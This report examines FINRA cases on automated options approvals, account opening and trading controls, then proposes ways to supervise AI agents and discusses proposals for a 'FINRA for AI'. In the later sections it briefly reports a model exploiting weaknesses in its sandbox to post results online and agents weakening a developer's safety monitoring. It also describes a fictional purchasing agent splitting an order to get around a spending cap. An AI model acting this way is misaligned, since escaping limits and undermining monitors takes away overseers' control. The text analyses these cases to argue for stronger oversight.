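A written procedure does not protect a firm that fails to enforce it. Dawson James Securities prohibited text messages about business, but its managers knew that staff sent them anyway. FINRA fined the firm $500,000, partly for failing to enforce the ban. In another case, FINRA (2025) found that a firm had assigned supervisors through "head count lists" that were never finalized or circulated and were full of mistakes about who reported to whom.

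### Robinhood's approval bots

An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a security at a set price. Customers can quickly lose a lot of money on some options trades. FINRA Rule 2360 therefore requires a firm to find out a customer's age, finances and investment experience, and requires a principal to decide in writing whether to approve the account for options trading.

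Robinhood Financial, which runs a trading app, used algorithms it called "option account approval bots" for much of its options account approval. FINRA found that the firm's principals exercised only limited oversight of the bots, which often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical. Since December 2017, Robinhood had approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags.

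Robinhood settled in 2021, without admitting or denying the charges, for a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution. This was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered, but it covered misleading information, system outages and unreported complaints as well as options approvals. More than $7 million of the restitution was for misleading statements and more than $5 million was for outages, so little or none was for the options approvals.

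Robinhood's outages are the clearest example of a system that did not suit the business. Its website and app shut down on March 2 and 3, 2020, while markets were unusually volatile. The firm did not use its business continuity plan because the plan covered only events that affected the firm's physical location. Robinhood's customers traded online, so the plan did not cover the failure most likely to hurt them.

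### Webull's checks

Webull Financial, another app-based broker, also automated its options approvals. FINRA's settlement document, *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2021070581401* (2023), details what went wrong between December 2019 and July 2021.

Webull's system considered only a customer's latest questionnaire, even when the firm had earlier answers that contradicted it. In June 2021, a 19-year-old applied five times within a week for level 3 options trading, which allowed more complex combinations of options. Each time he reported one to two years of options experience, and Webull rejected him because level 3 required three years. Immediately after the fifth rejection, he claimed more than five years, and the system approved him.

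The system could have caught this without looking at his earlier applications. Customers had to be 18 to open a brokerage account, so nobody under 21 could have had three years of experience. Webull still approved more than 2,500 customers under 21 for level 3.

Webull's procedures required principals to carry out a "reasonable amount of quality checks" on the approval system by hand each month. They reviewed fewer than 100 accounts a month, even when the firm approved tens or hundreds of thousands. In May 2021, Webull added a tool that rechecked approved accounts, but used it only to confirm that the approval system was working as intended. This check could not reveal flaws in the system's design, such as accepting the latest answer, which led it to approve the 19-year-old.

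The manual checks also missed a programming error. For almost a year, it led Webull to approve more than 9,000 accounts for basic options trading even though the customers had reported no investment experience.

The small number of checks may not fully explain why nobody noticed the errors. Suppose Webull approved 50,000 accounts a month and the 9,000 errors were spread evenly over 12 months. The error rate would be 1.5%, and a random sample of 20 accounts a month would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.985²⁴⁰) of including at least one error during the year. At 300,000 approvals a month, the chance would fall to about 45%. In either case, a principal who compared each sampled application with the firm's criteria would have had at least a fair chance of finding the fault.

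What reviewers check can matter as much as how many files they review. FINRA (2026) described a firm that regularly sampled customers' account statements but focused on whether the numbers were right. The firm missed that the statements mislabeled privately issued mortgage securities as government agency or corporate bonds.

Webull also used a list of words and phrases to find complaints in customers' messages. In December 2020, the firm received more than 88,000 written messages, and staff using the list escalated 15. Most were probably not complaints, but some callers that year had waited more than five hours to speak to someone. Such a low number of escalations should have made a supervisor suspect that the list was missing complaints.

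FINRA cited Rules 3110 and 2360, the rule on reporting complaints, and Rule 2010, which requires high standards of commercial honor. Webull accepted a censure and a $3 million fine without admitting or denying the findings. A senior manager had to certify within 180 days, with supporting exhibits, that the firm had fixed the problems. FINRA brought the case even though few of the wrongly approved customers had traded options at levels for which they were ineligible.

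From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could reapply, restricted sudden increases in claimed experience, and checked customers under 25 more closely. Comparing applications can miss changed answers if the firm leaves some applications out. TD Ameritrade's system compared each new options application only with earlier ones it had approved in the past 60 days. It ignored rejected applications, although rejected customers have the most reason to change their answers. FINRA found that the firm had given its highest level of options access, which required three years of experience, to more than 1,288 customers who, within the previous six months, had reported less than one year. TD Ameritrade paid $600,000.

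### Automated account opening at SoFi and Stash

From December 2018 to April 2019, SoFi Securities used "a largely automated process" to open cash management accounts, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SoFi Securities Hit With $1.1M FINRA Fine Over Theft in Cash Accounts* (2024). Thieves used stolen or fictitious identities to open about 800 accounts, moved in about $8.6 million from other people's accounts elsewhere, and withdrew about $2.5 million.

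SoFi relied on a vendor that scored each applicant and listed any red flags. Staff were supposed to review suspicious applications, but the system approved many automatically despite the flags. FA Magazine described one account that the system approved even though the applicant's name was invalid, the address did not exist, and the Social Security number had been issued before the stated date of birth and belonged to someone with a different name.

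The hypothetical firm whose tool approves any cash account scoring at least 80 could have the same problem. Ruth Hallam reviews a random sample of applications and those with borderline scores, but an application with a nonexistent address might score 90 if everything else looked normal. The firm should therefore block automatic approval when certain red flags appear, whatever the score.

SoFi would have found it hard to argue that one weakness was obvious only in hindsight, as firms accused of missing a weakness often can. Before the launch, a consultant had recommended that SoFi update its systems to recognize people whose other SoFi accounts it had rejected or closed for suspected fraud. SoFi launched without making the update, and some of those people opened accounts.

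SoFi self-reported the thefts to FINRA and settled for a censure and a $1.1 million fine, without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA cited Rule 3310(b), on anti-money-laundering programs, and Rule 2010, but not Rule 3110. It still assessed whether the firm's process was "reasonably designed" to verify customers' identities.

In March 2026, Stash Capital settled a similar case for $450,000 over failures in checking customers' identities, also without admitting or denying the findings, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Stash had approved about 350 accounts for applicants who gave only the last four digits of a Social Security number.

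Another law firm, Orrick (2026), reported that Stash's monitoring for suspicious activity relied solely on automated alerts for large or frequent deposits and withdrawals. Stash had no policy linking red flags at account opening to the customer's later activity. It failed to detect about 200 accounts opened with the same phone number, though its clearing firm flagged them.

FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention Program Failures* appears to cover the same case, although it does not name the firm. When automated checks rejected an application or gave no clear result, the firm ran more automated checks that did not address the reason for that result. If one check rejects an application because the address does not exist, a second check that confirms the phone number does not solve the problem.

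Firms can also be at fault for passing on a vendor's errors. One of Pershing's vendors failed to update the interest rates on at least 13,000 foreign securities, according to GRIP's *Riedl First Securities Company censured and fined for allegedly charging unfair prices*. Pershing's system kept showing the initial rates, and the firm sent wrong figures on about a million account statements. FINRA disciplined Pershing because the firm had no reasonable system for catching the errors.

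### Recent cases on trading controls

Nasdaq Texas's 2026 case against TD Securities (USA) cited the SEC's Market Access Rule and the exchange's own supervision rules. The case partly concerned traders' unreviewed overrides of automated order checks. FX News Group reported that the firm's limit based on average daily volume was also too high to back up its limits on single orders. A faulty program can send a thousand orders that are each just small enough to pass, and only a limit on the total would stop them.

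FINRA also fined an alternative trading system with weak surveillance $550,000 under Rules 3110, 3310 and 2010, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures*. The firm began introducing automated monitoring for spoofing and layering (entering orders at several prices to give a false impression of demand) only in November 2025. The case suggests that relying on people can also be unreasonable if they have no practical way to find a pattern spread over thousands of orders.

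### Questions an examiner could ask

The same failures recur in different types of software. The questions below are drawn from these cases and are not an official FINRA list.

| Question | Cases behind it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What relevant information does the software ignore? | Webull, TD Ameritrade | A list of the data the firm holds, with reasons for leaving any out |
| Can a good overall score outweigh a serious warning? | SoFi | Tests on applications that have one serious flaw |
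| What happens after the software rejects something? | Webull, Stash | Records of each new attempt and how staff resolved the original problem |
| How many results do people check, and against what? | Webull, the firm that sampled account statements | Review records that identify the source documents |
| Would the tests reveal a bad design as well as a malfunction? | Webull | Test cases written by someone who did not design the system |
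| Is the number of alerts plausible? | Webull, Stash | Results from messages or accounts with known problems |
| Has anyone warned the firm about this? | SoFi, Stash | The warning, the firm's decision and the date of each |
| Why did the firm choose this limit? | Flow Traders, TD Securities | Calculations based on the firm's normal trading |
| Has supervision kept up with growth? | Webull | Staff numbers and sample sizes alongside monthly volumes |

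Evidence from before the failure is the most persuasive. Suppose a chatbot misleads customers in June. If the firm has a note from March explaining why it reviews 300 chatbot answers a week, an examiner can judge that reasoning. An explanation written in July may be just as sensible, but it does not show that anyone considered the question beforehand.

A firm does not have to follow every recommendation it receives, but its supervision is hardest to defend when it has no record of responding to a warning. SoFi might have had a better defense if it had rejected its consultant's advice for a documented reason and used another control that dealt with the same risk.

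The examiner would also want to know who was responsible for each answer, although a supervisor's personal liability depends on the duties the firm had assigned them.

### Has FINRA brought a case about generative AI?

None of these cases involves a generative AI tool or an AI agent, and it is unclear whether FINRA has brought one that does. Such a case could be hard to spot. FINRA's rules are technology neutral (Mayer Brown, 2025), so FINRA would probably charge an ordinary violation of Rule 3110 and mention the AI only in the findings.

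Cases can also take years to appear. Stash settled almost three years after its last main violation, and SoFi about five years after. At SoFi's pace, the public might not learn about a 2026 failure until 2031.

The existing cases still give firms a good idea of what to look for. Webull's customers changed their answers until the software approved them, and an employee could similarly reword a request until a language model fulfills it. A firm that logs only the final, approved request would miss the earlier refusals, just as Webull's system did not take earlier applications into account.

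### What settlements cannot show

When a firm settles, it gives up its right to a hearing, and FINRA agrees not to bring another case against it on the same facts. A firm may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a hearing, so the findings may include points it could have successfully contested.

The size of a fine also doesn't reliably show how seriously FINRA takes a particular failure. Webull's $3 million fine covered its handling of complaints as well as its options approvals. FINRA reduced Dawson James's fine after considering the firm's revenue and financial resources. First Citizens Investor Services paid the same amount, $500,000, for failing to review more than 3.5 million staff emails, as LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026) reported.

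Regulators write settlements after the failure, when the missed warnings are easy to see. A 19-year-old's claim of five years of options experience should have looked wrong at the time. TD Ameritrade's 60-day limit is a less obvious mistake, because the firm had built a check for changed answers and may have thought it was enough.

Supervision that works does not lead to an enforcement case. Other brokers may have checked as few accounts as Webull did without making serious errors, or made the same errors without anyone finding out. Settlements therefore cannot show how often automated approvals fail or which controls work best. FINRA's examiners also see systems that work well, and FINRA could publish anonymized descriptions of some of them.

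## Applying these duties to AI agents outside finance

FINRA has no authority over the AI agents that hospitals, shops and factories use. A company outside finance could copy the way brokerage firms supervise software, and a legislature could require it to. Some of the practices, including staged release and a quick way to disable a system, are only suggestions even for brokerage firms. Each practice depends on conditions in brokerage that may not exist elsewhere.

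### Responsibility, supervisors and designers

A brokerage firm cannot pass responsibility for its software to a vendor. FINRA can enforce this because it knows who its member firms are, can demand their records and can end their business. Most companies that deploy AI agents outside finance are just as easy to identify. Contract and negligence law can make them pay for some of the harm their agents cause, but usually only after someone has suffered a loss and sued, whereas FINRA can penalize a firm for poor supervision before anyone loses money. A statute could easily make companies responsible for their agents, but it would have much less effect without a regulator to inspect them.

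The person who can fix a fault may also work for a different company from the one using the agent. A trading firm that wrote its own algorithm can rewrite it. A shop whose customer service agent invents refund terms can change the agent's instructions or stop using it, but usually only the model's developer can retrain the model. The developer's engineers don't work for the shop, just as a vendor's engineers are not normally associated persons of a brokerage firm. Making the shop responsible gives it a reason to choose and restrict its agent carefully, but it gives the developer a reason to improve the model only if customers can switch to a competitor or make the developer share their losses by contract. A law modeled on FINRA's rules would therefore need separate duties for developers.

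Any company can name a supervisor for each agent without a regulator requiring it. In brokerage, the supervisor has passed an examination and can lose the right to work in the industry. A warehouse manager has no license to lose, so the company has to provide the incentive, for example by including the agent's errors in the manager's performance review. The manager also needs the authority to stop the agent. Naming one person is particularly useful where several departments share an agent and each assumes another is watching it.

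The duty to register designers is the hardest to copy. It works in brokerage because equity trading has a common body of rules that an examination can cover, and many designers work for member firms. An agent that books freight and one that sorts patients' messages are subject to almost none of the same rules, and the people who built the underlying model probably don't work for the freight company or the hospital. A general examination for agent designers would have to be too broad to teach anyone much. Existing professional licenses are a better starting point. A hospital could require a registered nurse to approve the agent's rules for deciding which messages are urgent, even if a programmer wrote the software.

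### Limits, pilots and shutdown

The Market Access Rule's checks work because every order has a size, most have a price, and all pass through a broker-dealer. The firm can put the checks in one place and apply them to every order.

Few other agents meet both conditions. An agent that issues refunds comes close, since each refund has an amount and goes through a payment system. An agent that answers suppliers' emails might reveal a confidential price or promise an impossible delivery date, and neither mistake has a size that software can compare with a limit. The company can still cap things it can count, such as emails sent or files deleted. A cap of 50 deletions an hour stops the agent from emptying a drive, although it does not distinguish valuable files from worthless ones. Where counting does not help, the company can list the actions the agent may take and block everything else.

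Blocking an action is harder when an agent has other ways to get the same result. An agent without access to the payment system might email a supplier and order goods on credit. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but was running in an environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment until it could post them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a strong reason to keep controls where an agent cannot change them.

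A small pilot is informative in trading because the firm can see within seconds what price it got and can calculate its profit or loss every night. Mistakes outside trading can take longer to appear. A bad contract clause may not matter for two years, and an employer may never learn that an agent rejected a good applicant. A pilot still limits how many people a fault can affect, but the company has to look for errors, for instance by asking a recruiter to reassess 50 rejected applications.

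A pilot also covers only the tasks the agent performed. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and thorough testing costs more than most companies can afford. Even if an agent books meetings well, the company should run a new pilot before letting it negotiate with hotels.

Shutdown authority works well for AI agents outside finance if the company issues all of an agent's logins and can cancel them, but it works poorly if employees have lent the agent their own logins or the agent has handed work to another company's agents. A trading firm can value and sell the positions that a stopped algorithm leaves behind. But a hospital that stops its scheduling agent may have patients on the way to appointments that no employee knows about, so it needs a daily copy of the schedule and staff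 who can take over.

### Descriptions, old versions and yearly tests

FINRA suggests keeping a plain description of each trading algorithm and an archive of its code. A trading firm can do both because it usually has the code and knows what the algorithm should do. A company that rents an agent can describe the agent's purpose, permissions and limits, but it can't archive a model it accesses over the internet. It can save its own instructions, the list of connected tools, the model's version number and the logs. These records are enough to reconstruct what the agent did, though perhaps not to reproduce its actions. A company that needs to repeat old decisions exactly, such as an insurer facing appeals, has a reason to choose a model it can store itself.

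Yearly testing can work outside brokerage too, but it is too infrequent for a model that the vendor replaces every few months, so the company should also test after each significant change. The value of the executive's signature depends more on outside scrutiny. A brokerage executive knows that an examiner may compare the certificate with the firm's records, and the SEC penalized Knight Capital partly over the wording of its certificate. At an ordinary company, outsiders might never read the certificate. If a board, an insurer or a large customer asked for it, the executive would have a reason to read the test results before signing.

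### Do people catch AI's mistakes?

Most of these practices rely on a person noticing that something is wrong, as do most agents already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed in others, and in others contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt very confident. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, some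 of whom said they stopped checking closely after a run of good results.

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended in a wrong result. One participant, who had asked for a pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

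The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people using it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably.

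These results may not apply fully to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier research and counted nine studies in which people relied too heavily on automated advice and four in which they did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine recruited online workers with little stake in the answers. A supervisor whose career depends on the review may well be more careful. But registered principals have approved thousands of customer communications in which FINRA later found problems, so experience and personal liability are not enough to ensure sound review.

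Sending more decisions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five of a coding agent's actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. With 500, the reviewer can tire and start to approve everything. The problem can go unnoticed for a long time because approvals continue as usual, a condition that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation".

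The amount of review an agent needs is hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company choosing between two agents should therefore measure the review time each one needs.

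Reviewers should have a small number of cases, evidence that does not come from the agent, and enough time to use that evidence. Automatic checks should expose as many hidden errors as possible before a person reviews the cases.

### A supervision file for a purchasing agent

Marlow Garden Furniture, a fictional company with 300 employees, wants an AI agent to buy routine supplies such as packing tape and printer paper. Employees place about 600 of these orders a month, averaging $90 each. FINRA does not regulate the company, but its supervision file could borrow from brokerage practices.

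| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent turns employees' requests into orders from 60 approved suppliers. It works only on business days. |
| Owner | Elena Ruiz, head of purchasing. Sam Whitlock covers her absences. Neither receives a bonus based on the agent's savings. |
| Spending caps | $1,000 per order, $1,200 per supplier per day, $5,000 per day in total. The purchasing system enforces the caps, and the agent cannot change them. |
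| Blocked actions | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, accepting contracts, starting subscriptions, buying safety equipment or chemicals, and editing its own permissions or logs. |
| Pilot | Four weeks, one department, ten suppliers, at most $200 per order and $2,000 per week. Ruiz approves every order. |
| Conditions for expanding | At least 100 orders, with no duplicate, no unapproved supplier and at most two wrong items. |
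| Review after the pilot | Each morning, an accounts clerk who does not report to Ruiz checks five random orders from the previous business day and every order above $500. |
| Evidence | The clerk compares the employee's request with the supplier's confirmation, without using the agent's summary. |
| Shutdown | Ruiz, Whitlock or the clerk cancels the agent's login, confirms that no more orders are leaving, lists unshipped orders and phones suppliers to cancel the wrong ones. Staff then order by hand. |
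| Restart | The finance director approves it in writing after reading an explanation of the fault. |
| Archive | Instructions, permissions, model version, caps and logs, with the dates each was in use. |
| Tests | Someone outside purchasing tests the caps, blocks and shutdown every year and after each change of model. The chief executive reads and signs the yearly results. |

The company also needs to deal with orders placed by email, so it tells its suppliers in writing that it will pay only for orders with a number from its purchasing system. All valid orders then pass through that system, much as trades pass through a broker. A supplier could still argue in court that an email from the agent was a binding order, but the notice makes such disputes less likely.

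Suppose an employee asks for 40 rolls of tape, which cost $3 each. The supplier sells tape in cases of 12, and the agent mistakenly tries to order 40 cases for $1,440. The purchasing system rejects the order because it exceeds $1,000. The agent then splits it into two orders of 20 cases, at $720 each. The system accepts the first but rejects the second, which would take the day's spending with that supplier above $1,200. The next morning, the clerk checks the $720 order against the request because it is above $500, and finds that the company is about to receive 240 rolls. The clerk phones the supplier and tells Ruiz, who changes the agent's instructions so that it must stop and ask when the system rejects an order.

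The spending caps provided most of the protection. Price is a good measure of harm for a share order but a poor one for many other purchases. The caps would not stop a cheap but dangerous mistake, such as buying a $4 respirator filter of the wrong type, so the file blocks all purchases of safety equipment.

Reviewing five random orders a day, or about 105 a month, is adequate but not generous. If 2% of orders are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect reviewer has about an 88% chance of finding at least one in a month. If the clerk recognizes only half of the errors, the chance falls to about 65%. The pilot has similar limits, since even 100 orders without an error would be consistent with an error rate of about 3%, or 18 wrong orders a month at full volume.

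### Proposals for a "FINRA for AI"

No regulator requires Marlow to keep this file, and a competitor can save money by skipping the work. FINRA solves that problem for brokerage firms because they must join and the SEC backs its rules. In 2026 several people proposed a similar body for AI, but it was meant for developers of the most advanced models.

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argued that competition prevents AI companies from acting safely on their own. A developer that spends longer on testing releases its model later and may lose customers and investors. If every developer had to belong to one organization and follow its safety rules, none would lose by being careful. Thomas also argued that developers know far more about their models than the government does, and that an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire experts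 and could update its rules faster than Congress.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. AI companies would fund a standards body whose board included independent technical experts. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become mandatory for models distributed in the United States. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the work had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

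*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a FINRA-like organization with compulsory membership for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The government could later replace this threshold with a capability test. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The organization's staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the organization to sign off on safety tests. These officers are the closest match in the proposals to FINRA's registered principals.

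Otherwise, these plans borrow FINRA's structure but leave out most of its supervision duties. They would test a model for risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would not require Marlow to name an owner for its purchasing agent or cap the agent's spending, so a developer could pass every test while its customers ran agents unsupervised.

Other proposals would license several private regulators or auditors. In one version, often called regulatory markets, a government-organized expert group sets standards and licenses private auditors, and developers need an auditor's approval before deploying a model. In another, companies that voluntarily join a government-certified private regulator get some protection from lawsuits. Supporters hope that competition between regulators will produce better and cheaper methods. Thomas objected that the expert group would have to repeat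 much of the auditors' testing to judge its quality, and that companies can avoid a voluntary system.

An article from the Cato Institute proposed a network of specialized bodies, each under the federal agency that already handles the relevant risk. The body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the body for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. A shared minimum standard would discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient body.

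### Objections to self-regulation

Critics most often object that the industry would control its own regulator, and they can point to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cited an analysis by the economic consulting firm SLCG of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

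An AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more politically influential than a typical brokerage firm. Thomas replied that a small group is easier for the public and the government to watch, and that developers would want the body to scrutinize their rivals. The second claim is plausible when a rule costs one developer more than another. But if a weak rule saves them all money, no developer has a reason to complain, and only the independent board members and the government can push for a stronger one.

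In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They would use only money from outside the industry to write the standards, but would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) argued that self-regulators could play a narrow role but could not replace public oversight.

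The standards could also be vague. FINRA's phrase "reasonably designed" is open-ended, but decades of notices and disciplinary cases have given it some content. An AI regulator would start with no such guidance. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models, and that a certificate soon loses its value when the model keeps changing. They suggested certifying a developer's testing and monitoring processes instead, and stating that early results are provisional. FINRA judges supervisory systems in much the same way, so this part of its approach should carry over.

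Supporters also say that self-regulation would be quick. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that advanced AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. But FINRA itself took 22 months to get from its first request for comments on registering algorithm designers to a rule in force, and Notice 26-14 on customer communications could take nearly as long just to reach an SEC decision. Thomas would let minor changes, such as updated tests, take effect immediately and give the government a period to suspend them. That would speed up technical updates, but a new duty for developers would still need the slower process.

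The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to the voluntary start in Hassabis's plan. He understood the practical case for it but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the system mandatory. His concern is reasonable because a developer that expects to fail a voluntary test can decline to take it.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

A FINRA for AI would also face the constitutional objections that brokerage firms have raised against FINRA. The main recent case involves Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker-dealer. In March 2022, a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued that October, arguing that FINRA exercises government power without the controls the Constitution requires, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional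 Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

Alpine was still appealing the panel's decision within FINRA when FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it for violating an order to stop its conduct. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through this proceeding before the SEC reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but FINRA changed its rules to require that review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case went back to the trial court.

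On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found she had no jurisdiction over the other, which concerns the right to a jury trial. Alpine would have to take that claim directly to a federal appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explained.

Howell ruled largely on the grounds that FINRA is a private organization with private origins, so its staff are not government officers whom the President must appoint or control, and that it is subordinate to the SEC, which can change its rules and review its disciplinary decisions. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar challenges, responded that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because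 the agency works from a record that FINRA's own process produced. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal.

The ruling helps the case for an AI body but does not settle it. Howell emphasized that the industry founded FINRA's predecessor in 1939 without government intervention, so a court might take a different view of an AI body created by Congress or the President. Thomas's first plan would help because the government would recognize an existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, as the self-regulator. Government review would be easier to copy than FINRA's private origin, because the law could let an agency reject the body's rules and reconsider its penalties.

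More review also means more delay. The Cato Institute's article noted that Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over self-regulators in 1975, after lighter oversight had left gaps. An AI body could likewise come under tighter federal control and lose the speed that was the reason for creating it. The article suggested that private bodies handle research, testing and routine audits, and that a federal agency make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer or block a model.

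Some critics think review is not enough. Morgan argued in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA enforces federal law and that only officers appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause may do so. Howell rejected this argument in Alpine's case, but Morgan's organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made it in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If a higher court accepted it, a private body could still test models and publish the results, but government officials would have to enforce the rules. Congress could also give an ordinary agency the power to require named supervisors, spending caps and yearly tests, because none of these duties requires a private regulator.
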